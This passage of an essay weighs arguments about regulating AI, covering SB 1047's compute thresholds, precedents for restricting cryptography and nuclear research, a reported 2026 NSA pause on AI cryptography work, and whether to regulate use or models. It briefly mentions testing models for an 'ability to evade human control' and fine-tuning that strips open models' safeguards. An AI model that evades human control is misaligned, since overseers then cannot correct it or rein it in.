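a16z's letter of August 2024 handled the comparison better. Ramaswamy recalled export rules of the 1990s that restricted fast computers, and pointed out that today's smartphones would break them. In a footnote, Andreessen Horowitz cited an iPhone that does 15.8 trillion operations a second. He did not say that SB 1047 would cover phones, and it would not have. That iPhone would need about 200,000 years of continuous work to reach the threshold. The bill did use one speed, 10^20 operations a second, to define the computing clusters whose owners had to identify their customers. Matching such a cluster would take about six million of the phones.

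Ramaswamy still made a mistake about the numbers, since he compared entire training runs with the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group whose data he cited, has since published these estimates for the three models he named:

| Model | Estimated compute for the whole training run | Share of SB 1047's threshold for new models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
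| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |

By these figures, GPT-4 did not reach even the lower number, though the estimate for it is rough. The right comparison was with 10^26. Ramaswamy predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year from his count of three, but the correct count was zero.

His broader worry was better founded. In February 2025, six months after the letter, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded 10^26 operations. The main projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The paper concluded that governments would have to raise their thresholds or cope with a large number of models.

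Cheaper chips would not by themselves have brought small companies under SB 1047, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. If the price of 10^26 operations had fallen below that amount, the bill would no longer have covered a model trained with that much computation. The Assembly committee worried that the legislature might one day have to lower the dollar figure to keep dangerous models covered.

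### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Horowitz's side could reply best by giving up the claim about banning mathematics and arguing that a threshold singles out companies by how much they calculate, which shows little about how dangerous their models are and will show even less as algorithms improve. Midha made a version of this argument but drew the wrong conclusion from it. He said that models using far less than 10^26 operations would soon match the abilities of a 10^26 model, and that the threshold would therefore "quickly expand" to cover many more models. But the law comes to cover more models because budgets grow. Better algorithms make it miss dangerous models, as Newsom feared, because a model that uses less compute falls below the threshold.

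The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and cites a 2024 study in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of two to six each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the yearly improvement in efficiency at a factor of 3 to 60. At a factor of 3, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years, and at 60 it would do so in about seven months. *The Closing Window*, which supports restraining AI, warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

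The range is so wide because the evidence is poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and the tests that researchers use to compare models soon become too easy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of the research, gives a rough best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

Some evidence also suggests that small developers benefit less than these averages imply. Earlier research had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of that gain by training small language models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements helped only a little, and the ones tested this way gave less than a tenfold gain altogether. The exception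 was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

If the advantage keeps growing with scale, most of the progress has benefited companies that were already spending heavily, and a startup can't just wait two years and then train a frontier model cheaply. This would make compute a better measure than the headline figures imply. But it is very uncertain whether the advantage keeps growing. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's survey points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to training runs about 100,000 times larger. The survey also argues that much of the progress came from better data. One way to get better data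 is *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's abilities for about 3% of the training compute.

Even a perfect measure of training compute would miss improvements made after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem many times, or connecting it to tools. An ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might then need only 10^24. None of the EU, US or British thresholds that Ansari reviewed counts the compute used after training.

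Fine-tuning is an even clearer example of a small computation with a large effect. The Assembly committee compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's training text, about 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to start changing how its models behave. The committee estimated that those examples contain roughly 200,000 tokens, less than a ten-millionth of the training text. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold was almost a third of the compute for training a new covered model, so somebody could have removed a model's safeguards using far less compute than that.

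Compute is a poor proxy for danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". How much this matters depends on what the law uses compute to decide. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models properly. It says that a mistake does little harm when the law imposes a duty such as registering a model, but that a law that stops companies from releasing models needs a more careful weighing of costs and benefits.

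SB 1047 used compute and cost to determine which developers had to test their models, but it banned release based on whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. A developer could still have released a harmless model above the threshold, but the law would not have covered a dangerous model below it, which seems the worse error. The bill would have let a state agency revise the compute figure from 2027. Midha had complained that a fixed threshold would soon be obsolete, while Ramaswamy complained in a letter that the power to change it gave regulators too much discretion. A threshold has to be either fixed or adjustable, but a law can limit regulators' discretion by setting criteria for changes.

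### Laws that measure something else as well

Newer laws rely less on compute alone. In the EU, the strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The developer can contest this presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other factors, such as its size and training data.

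SB 53, which California passed in 2025 after the veto of SB 1047, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act also has a revenue test. Revenue is an even worse measure of danger than compute, since a company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model. The test is meant to spare small companies, and the burden on them has been a16z's main practical complaint. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, told The Cognitive Revolution in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that he wants to avoid rules whose costs outweigh their benefits, particularly for startups, and that this "doesn't mean total deregulation". His view of costs and benefits is open to debate, but it is much harder to argue that a law restricts mathematics when its heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue.

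Horowitz's argument therefore holds only as a criticism of compute thresholds, which catch some harmless models, miss some dangerous ones and need regular updating. That is a good reason to measure what models can do instead. But before a model's release, usually only its developer can test it or let others test it, so a law based on capabilities must require developers to do one or the other. That requirement is model-level regulation, which a16z was trying to prevent.

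## Has the US government restricted mathematics, and did it threaten to for AI?

SB 1047 would not have banned any mathematics, but Horowitz's fear has some precedent. The US government has at times tried to keep mathematical and scientific work secret or stop it from leaving the country. Andreessen and Horowitz say an official told them in 2024 that the government could do the same to AI.

### Encryption as a munition

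Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies and spies were long its main users, and in the early 1990s the United States still listed encryption software as a munition, along with missiles and tanks. Americans could write and use strong encryption within the country, but they needed a licence from the State Department to send it abroad or post it where foreigners could download it.

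Netscape, the browser company that Andreessen co-founded, therefore made two versions of its software. The American version used 128-bit keys, while the export version used 40-bit keys, which are short enough for a determined person to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, decrypted a message from the export version by this method in about eight days, using his institute's spare computers.

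Officials treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 they let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing encryption programs but not a floppy disk of the same programs. Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread overseas, published its code as a book, which anyone abroad could scan. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

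The government gave up most of these controls on encryption in January 2000. They are the best historical evidence for the claim that regulating mathematics is futile. The controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years, but they could not keep it from foreigners, because the methods were public and any home computer could run them. A frontier AI model is harder to copy because its developer can keep the weights secret.

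The export limits on fast computers that Ramaswamy recalled in a16z's letter applied to machines, not to knowledge. In 1996 an American company needed a licence to sell a military customer in China or Russia a computer that could do more than 2 billion operations a second. Ordinary computers kept overtaking such limits, and by 2002 the general limit for those countries was 190 billion operations a second. Throughout this period, Americans could buy computers of any speed.

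### Is code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method both as a paper and as source code, the form in which programmers write programs. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published, which American courts very rarely allow. A federal trial judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals panel also agreed, by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the rules let officials refuse a licence at their discretion, without prompt court review.

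*Bernstein v. United States*, often cited as the case that made code speech, ended without a final ruling on appeal. The appeals panel said it was not deciding that all software is expressive, and it did not rule on object code, the form that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case before more judges, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place.

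The ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. A different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges must also consider what the code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The court sent the case back to the trial court because the export rules had changed, without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

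The next year, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* dealt with a working program that the government did want to suppress. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Federal law forbids distributing such programs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but still upheld an order to take it down. It reasoned that Congress had targeted what the program does when run, regardless of any ideas it might express. Such a law has to pass an easier test. It must serve a substantial public interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary.

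So "code is speech" is true of source code, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular law is constitutional.

### What the cases imply for model weights

None of these cases concerned model weights, and legal scholars disagree about how the cases apply to them. A programmer can learn Bernstein's method by reading his source code, but even an expert learns very little from reading a trillion weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, relied partly on this difference in his 2024 Lawfare article *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Peter Salib of the University of Houston goes further in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that even the text a model writes is unprotected because no person is communicating through it.

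Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment does protect much of what models write, partly because users have a right to read it and to use it in their own speech. If they are right, a law against models that express certain opinions would probably be unconstitutional. A ban on publishing weights might also be unconstitutional if its purpose was to stop people from reading what the model writes. Open-weight developers could add that publishing weights contributes to research because scientists study and modify them, even though nobody reads the numbers themselves.

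SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models seems closer to the law in *Corley*, since it depended on whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, not on the views the model expressed. A court might still have refused to apply it to open weights if the ban blocked much more publication than safety required. A rule that developers need an official's permission before they publish weights would be easier to challenge, because it would give officials the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. Duties to secure a computer system or test a model have little to do with publishing. A duty to publish safety reports raises a separate First Amendment question, since the amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak.

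The government once issued a rule that restricted weights directly. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send them to most countries. The rule exempted published weights, which avoided most of the free-speech problem. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

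### Secret physics and secret ciphers

The official in Andreessen's story compared AI to nuclear physics, where the government has gone furthest in making knowledge secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them is secret from the moment somebody creates it, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such data "born secret". The government reads the law as covering even data that a private citizen works out without seeing a classified file.

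This did not make whole areas of physics disappear. Physicists went on publishing research about the nucleus, and in the 1950s the government released a great deal of information about reactors. Secrecy could also reveal the work it was meant to hide. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, before there was any such law. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942.

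Horowitz told The Innermost Loop that classification "didn't do anything positive", because the Soviet Union got the bomb's design anyway. But it did so through spies, which is as much an argument for better security as against secrecy. He also wondered whether officials had hidden discoveries that would have advanced physics since the 1940s, though he said he did not know what they had classified.

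The courts have hardly tested the born-secret rule. In 1979 *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication because he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to a nuclear war. Six months later a local newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped *United States v. Progressive*, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ever decided whether Congress can make a citizen's own ideas secret as soon as the citizen has them.

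Mathematicians and engineers have had more trouble with patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device and could have gone to prison for discussing it. He and his university protested, and the government withdrew the order within months.

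The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, was alarmed in those years because academics had started doing serious cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees, J. A. Meyer, warned a professional society for engineers in a letter that publishing cryptography papers might break arms-export rules. The agency said Meyer had acted on his own. After the warning, Stanford's lawyers advised that the cryptographer Martin Hellman, who had tenure, present his students' papers at a conference that autumn in case presenting them led to prosecution.

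In 1978 the Justice Department weakened the threat by advising the White House that it would be unconstitutional to use the existing export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their own work on cryptography. In 1981 a group of academics and NSA representatives recommended a voluntary system, in which researchers could send the NSA their papers before publication and were free to ignore its objections.

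### The White House meeting

Andreessen and Horowitz met Biden administration officials in May 2024 and have since described one exchange about mathematics at least three times. Andreessen described it in July 2024, on the podcast in which he and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump, and again that December on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly*. Horowitz described it in February 2026.

| | Andreessen, July 2024 | Andreessen, December 2024 | Horowitz, February 2026 |
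|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected that AI is math | Andreessen and Horowitz | Andreessen | Horowitz |
| Who answered | Unnamed officials | Unnamed officials | One unnamed official |
| What the government did to physics | Classified entire areas, and the research "vanished" | Classified entire areas, and whole branches "went dark" | Restricted nuclear physics in the 1940s, and some of it is still classified |
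| What it could do to AI | "we will classify any area of math" that seems to lead "in a bad direction" | The same to "the math underneath AI", if it decides it needs to | "Yes, we can do that" |

In all three versions, one of the partners said that restricting AI would mean restricting mathematics, and an official replied that the government had already done something similar to nuclear physics. Two people who were there report this exchange, and it is quite believable that an official gave a glib answer to a provocative argument.

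Andreessen's and Horowitz's accounts differ on whether it was a threat. According to Fortune, Andreessen introduced his July version by saying "This was verbatim", and said he could not tolerate the idea of linear algebra "being declared a state secret". But his December version is worded differently and makes the threat conditional. In Horowitz's version, the official says only that the government has the power.

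Even that answer is ambiguous, because Horowitz had just mentioned both outlawing parts of math and limiting how much of it people do. "Yes, we can do that" might refer to a limit on computation, though the comparison with nuclear physics suggests secrecy. The official doesn't describe a plan, a draft order or a date in any of the three versions.

The partners' word is the only evidence that it happened. Neither names the official in these interviews, and neither Fortune's article nor TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* quotes a reply from anyone in the government. TechCrunch pointed out that nobody outside the meeting knew whom Andreessen had met or how those people would remember it. The partners also had a reason to tell the story vividly, since it helped explain why they were backing Trump. A smaller interest is that Andreessen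 and his wife were early investors in Weiss's publication, The Free Press, which disclosed this in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

In December Andreessen also made a more serious accusation, that officials had told him not to fund AI startups because AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" that the government would control and protect from competition. Such a plan would have limited who could sell AI, without making any mathematics secret.

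The officials he heard may have been predicting how an expensive industry would develop. On the July podcast, which Masnick quotes, Horowitz complained that the White House thought it knew "that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies would be able to build big models. An investor in startups could easily have taken that forecast for a policy, especially if the same officials favoured rules that large companies would find easier to follow.

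Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had been in a room with administration officials and other companies but had never heard of a scheme to let only a few firms build AI and then tell them what to do, according to TechCrunch. This counts against Andreessen's December accusation but isn't decisive, because Altman may have attended different meetings from Andreessen and OpenAI would presumably have been one of the chosen firms. His denial also doesn't address the remark about classifying mathematics.

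David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, revived the story on 1 March 2026 by replying "True" to a clip of the December interview. He added that the Biden staff responsible had gone to work for Anthropic. Two days earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company had tried to limit how the military used it. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site that repeated the accusation, reported that the post had drawn nearly 60 million views. Sacks was not in the Biden administration and offered no new evidence about the meeting. If former officials did join Anthropic, that is not evidence of what any of them said in May 2024.

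### What Executive Order 14110 required

The Biden administration's orders are much better documented than what its officials said. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report to the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. These companies had to describe their training, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

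The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order did not cap the size of models, require a licence to train one or classify any mathematics. It also required the administration to study open-weight models. The resulting report, published two weeks after Andreessen's July podcast, recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for the time being.

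The order made the reports compulsory, but a company that filed them could carry on training. Fortune overstated the order by writing that it would regulate who could operate supercomputers, and TechCrunch understated it by calling it a series of voluntary commitments. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as promised in his party's platform.

The White House could not have made AI mathematics secret by itself either. Under the rules for ordinary government secrets in 2024, officials could classify only information that the government owned, produced or controlled. They also could not classify basic research unless it was clearly related to national security. To classify a private company's new training method, the administration would have needed a law for AI like the Atomic Energy Act, and that law would have raised the constitutional question that *The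 Progressive*'s case left open. Linear algebra could not realistically have been made secret, because universities everywhere teach it.

### The cryptography pause of 2026

Two years later, under Trump, the government did ask AI companies to pause some mathematical research. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies told the government. On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged the operators of classified systems to move faster to *post-quantum* encryption, designed to withstand future quantum computers. The New York Times reported the next day that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research.

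Google had paused too, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The sources said that Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. However, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

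The NSA has also proposed rules for future work. People in the AI industry might need security clearances to do sensitive cryptography, the agency might see any important finding first, and companies might have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the government did require clearances, it would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. The requirement would also be open to a challenge like Bernstein's, particularly if it stopped private researchers from publishing their own results.

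In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies do not announce a pause. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", do not affect the new post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also say they have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

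The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should carefully disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use, since engineers need time to fix those systems. But she opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so less research would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. She also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

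The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This futility argument is stronger here than it was against SB 1047, because anyone might discover a weakness in a cipher, and once someone knows the method they can explain it in a paper. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

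The NSA has a reasonable case for a short delay. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and there would be less to steal if the companies stopped looking for attacks. A delay of a few months could also give banks and hospitals time to replace vulnerable encryption, but they can do this well only if they know what is vulnerable. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that neither the government nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. He understands that the experts who know have promised to keep quiet.

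Horowitz's phrase "outlawing parts of math" fits this episode much better than SB 1047. The NSA asked companies to stop looking for a certain kind of mathematical result, whereas the bill did not restrict what they could research. The NSA also made its request privately, without the public debate that SB 1047 had, and no published rule specifies what the companies may study or how they could appeal. VandeHei describes the agency's wider scrutiny of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime", and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, a company may find it hard to refuse a formally voluntary request.

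Altman defended the government's role on a16z's podcast on 6 December. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it, and said officials were right to decide who sees what and when. One can accept that for encryption and still favour quite different rules for AI developers in general. The safeguards that the two companies are adding to their models are an ordinary safety measure, of the kind SB 1047 would have required for the gravest harms. The pause on research works against another part of such regulation, the reporting of dangerous abilities, because developers have to look for those abilities before they can report them. OpenAI and Anthropic found these weaknesses by testing their models' abilities before release.

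## Is an AI model a neutral tool, so that only its users should be regulated?

The argument that AI is just math appears mostly in interviews. When a16z's policy staff write for legislators, they mainly argue that the law should hold whoever misuses a model responsible. This is a better argument, and people outside the firm make it too.

### The case for regulating use

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues that governments have long regulated how people use technology rather than how companies make it. If someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers don't pass a special law about making hammers. The protocols that carry web pages and email had no special rules either. Perault thinks existing laws on fraud, civil rights, unfair trade and competition already cover most harmful uses of AI, and that prosecutors mainly need training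 and resources to enforce them.

In a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), Ramaswamy, a former prosecutor, gave an example from cybercrime. In the United States, he said, it is a crime to send out malicious software that compromises other people's computers, but not to write it. Security testers write much the same code to find weaknesses, so a ban on writing it would hurt defenders. He also argued that rules written too early miss their target. Nobody in 1998 could have written sensible rules for social media, because they couldn't have predicted what it would become.

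On the same podcast, Casado said there is "no single definition for AI" and that the old definitions now look silly. A law that describes a particular kind of system will therefore have loopholes, but a law against fraud doesn't need to mention AI.

Andrew Ng compares an AI model to an electric motor, which might go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) predicts that if motor manufacturers had to pay whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He wants regulators to look at the blender and the bomb instead. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum, he says a model is "essentially a piece of math" until someone builds a product with it. He adds that judging a model by its training compute is like judging a motor by its horsepower, since even a small motor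 can run machinery in a bioweapons lab.

The argument is especially strong for open-weight models. Ng points out that there is no known way to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. A developer who was liable for any resulting harm would have a good reason not to release the model. Casado thinks American companies are already holding back from releasing open models because of uncertainty about regulation and copyright lawsuits. He estimates that about 80% of the startups that pitch him a product built on an open model use a Chinese one.

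His figure doesn't show the cause, though. Casado himself says regulation is only part of the explanation. Another part, he says, is that the leader in a technology usually sells its best product, while the runner-up gives its own away. Still, a company that earns nothing from a download has little reason to accept liability for it.

### Who counts as a user?

Suppose a company builds a diagnostic program on top of someone else's model and sells it to a hospital, where a doctor uses it. The company, the hospital and the doctor all use the model, so "regulate use" could mean quite different laws.

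Ng wants medical devices and self-driving cars to be safe and loan software to be fair, which means the companies that make these products would have duties to meet before anyone gets hurt. He would also demand more transparency from a company whose chatbot has 100 million users than from a research project with 100 testers. Several of the largest developers run popular chatbots, so his rules would apply to them for operating the chatbots, though not for training the models.

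a16z has moved in the same direction since 2024, when Midha wanted no liability for developers at all. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would let states go on hearing injury claims. Companies that offer AI to minors would have to give parents controls and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Developers of powerful models would have to disclose basic facts, such as a model's intended uses and the period its training data covers. The plan also suggests that a federal office could test for dangerous abilities, including help with chemical weapons and "the ability to evade human control".

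Perault complained in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that people hear "regulate use, do not regulate development" as "do not regulate". The firm's plan does include regulation, which supports his complaint, but it also undermines the slogan, because a duty to disclose facts about a model is a mild form of model-level regulation. The plan exempts less powerful models from that duty, so Congress would have to define a model and decide how to measure its power. Casado's objection about definitions applies to those decisions as much as to SB 1047. The firm and the bill's supporters still disagree, largely about how much developers should have to do and whether states or only Congress may require it.

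### Cars, databases and motors

On the podcast, Perault asked Casado why governments shouldn't regulate AI, since they regulate cars and airlines. Casado answered that a computer installed in an aircraft is subject to extra rules, but that new rules for AI itself would need evidence of new risks.

Governments regulate how companies make cars as well as how people drive them. A driver who speeds breaks the law, and so does a company that sells cars without proper brakes or seat belts. American carmakers certify their own cars, but regulators can order a recall. Drug companies face stricter rules, because they have to test a drug and get approval before selling it. Aircraft manufacturers need approval for their designs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar point about lawsuits in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, his reply to Ng and other critics of the bill.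 He writes that we take it for granted that the authorities can sue over harm in almost every other industry, "from cars to airplanes to medicine".

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued against state AI laws in a conversation with a16z by comparing AI to cars. A state may set its own speed limits, he said, but there would be "nationwide chaos" if California could redesign everybody's engines. California has set its own limits on car exhaust since the 1960s, with federal permission, and they have forced changes to engines. More than a dozen states adopted the same limits, and cars remained available. In 2025 Congress voted to cancel the permission for some of the newest rules. The vote supports Frazier's view that such decisions belong to Congress, but the earlier history doesn't support his prediction of chaos.

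Even ordinary hardware is more regulated than the analogies suggest. Perault is right that no single law governs how companies build computers, but an American manufacturer has to test a personal computer for radio interference before selling it. Federal rules also set a minimum efficiency for most industrial motors of one horsepower or more. These rules don't refute Ng, since they have nothing to do with bombs, but they show that governments regulate how things are made when that is what causes a problem.

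Midha's comparison with databases is the weakest of the three, because a model generates text that nobody put in, and its developer can't list in advance what that text will be. A database returns records that someone entered, and its owner can look up or delete a particular record.

Ng's motor is a better comparison. You cannot tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and you often cannot tell whether a model's output will do harm by reading it, because the same persuasive letter may go to a customer or to the victim of a swindle. But a motor contains no instructions for building a bomb. Someone else has to design the rest of the weapon, and Ng would have regulators step in at that point. With a general-purpose chatbot, the user may only need to type a request, so there may be no separate product for a regulator to inspect. Companies can also test for some dangers before anyone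 chooses a use. An AI company can test whether its model will guide an amateur through making nerve gas, just as a motor company can test whether its motor overheats.

### What the law expects of toolmakers

Under American law, the maker of a component that isn't defective, such as a motor, is generally not liable for a dangerous product that another company builds with it, unless the maker had a substantial part in designing that product. The maker is liable if the component itself is defective, just as a toolmaker is liable if a defective hammer's head flies off.

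A product can be defective because it was made incorrectly, its design is unsafe or it lacks proper warnings. Many courts judge a design by asking whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a different one that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. California's courts may also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

Foreseeable risks include some kinds of misuse and accident. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver sued because the steering column had struck his head in a collision. General Motors argued that cars are not made to be crashed. The appeals court ruled that crashes are a foreseeable result of driving, so carmakers must take reasonable care to make crashes less harmful.

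This largely answers Ramaswamy's objection about foresight. A company is not normally liable for a use that nobody could have anticipated, and a safety law can list the few harms it covers. Nobody in 1998 could foresee social media, but people already anticipate some dangers from AI. For example, a16z's own plan for Congress names cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as dangers the government should study.

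Judges are more reluctant to blame a manufacturer for somebody else's deliberate crime, though they sometimes do if the crime was exactly what the manufacturer should have guarded against. Congress went further in 2005 by barring most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The law has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break the rules on selling guns. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously relied on the law to reject a suit by Mexico against American gun companies.

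"Blame the shooter, not the manufacturer" is therefore close to the law on guns, but the industry needed a special statute to get it. An AI developer that wants exemption from all liability for misuse is asking for similar special treatment. Comparing AI to a hammer doesn't justify that request, because hammer makers have no such protection.

American courts developed product law for physical goods, and how far it applies to AI is still uncertain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a bereaved mother's product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, and the parties later settled. A European Union directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

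### When the maker cannot take it back

Unlike a carmaker, the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall its product once people have downloaded it. Gun makers also lose control of their products, but a buyer cannot copy a gun a million times for free, as someone can with a downloaded model.

The best analogy may be a factory machine with a removable guard. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable because it had sold the machine in a safe condition. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder whose owner had removed the guard, the same court held that the manufacturer might still have a duty to warn people against using the machine that way. Courts in some other states ask whether the manufacturer could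 have foreseen the alteration.

Midha's example of a carmaker and an altered car relies on the reasoning in *Robinson*. But as Ng says, a developer that publishes weights can be nearly certain that someone will remove the safeguards. It therefore makes sense to test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed before release, while there is still time to act on the results. Holding the developer liable for everything that strangers later do with the model would be much harsher and would probably end many open releases. Open-weight developers therefore have a stronger case than other developers against liability after release, though a weaker one against testing beforehand.

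### The argument about neutrality

Philosophers and historians argued about whether technology is neutral long before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. In a 1980 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner recounted a story that the planner Robert Moses had bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from his beaches. Historians have since questioned the story, partly because buses were banned from the parkways anyway. Winner argued more broadly that a physical design can settle a political question, such as who gets to use a beach, for decades.

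The historian Melvin Kranzberg wrote in 1986 that technology "is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". He meant that a technology often has effects well beyond its purpose, and that these effects differ from place to place. His examples included the pesticide DDT, which damaged wildlife but also saved many people in India from malaria.

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, argues that tools are neutral because only people have values. In his view, if Moses wanted to keep poor people off the beach, the prejudice belonged to Moses, and nobody would find it by examining his bridges.

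Pitt may well be right, but his view doesn't imply that only users are responsible. Moses was the builder of the bridges, not a user, and a low bridge stops a bus whether or not the bridge has values. To excuse developers, someone would need to show something like that a tool has no effect on what people do, which is a different claim from saying that it has no values.

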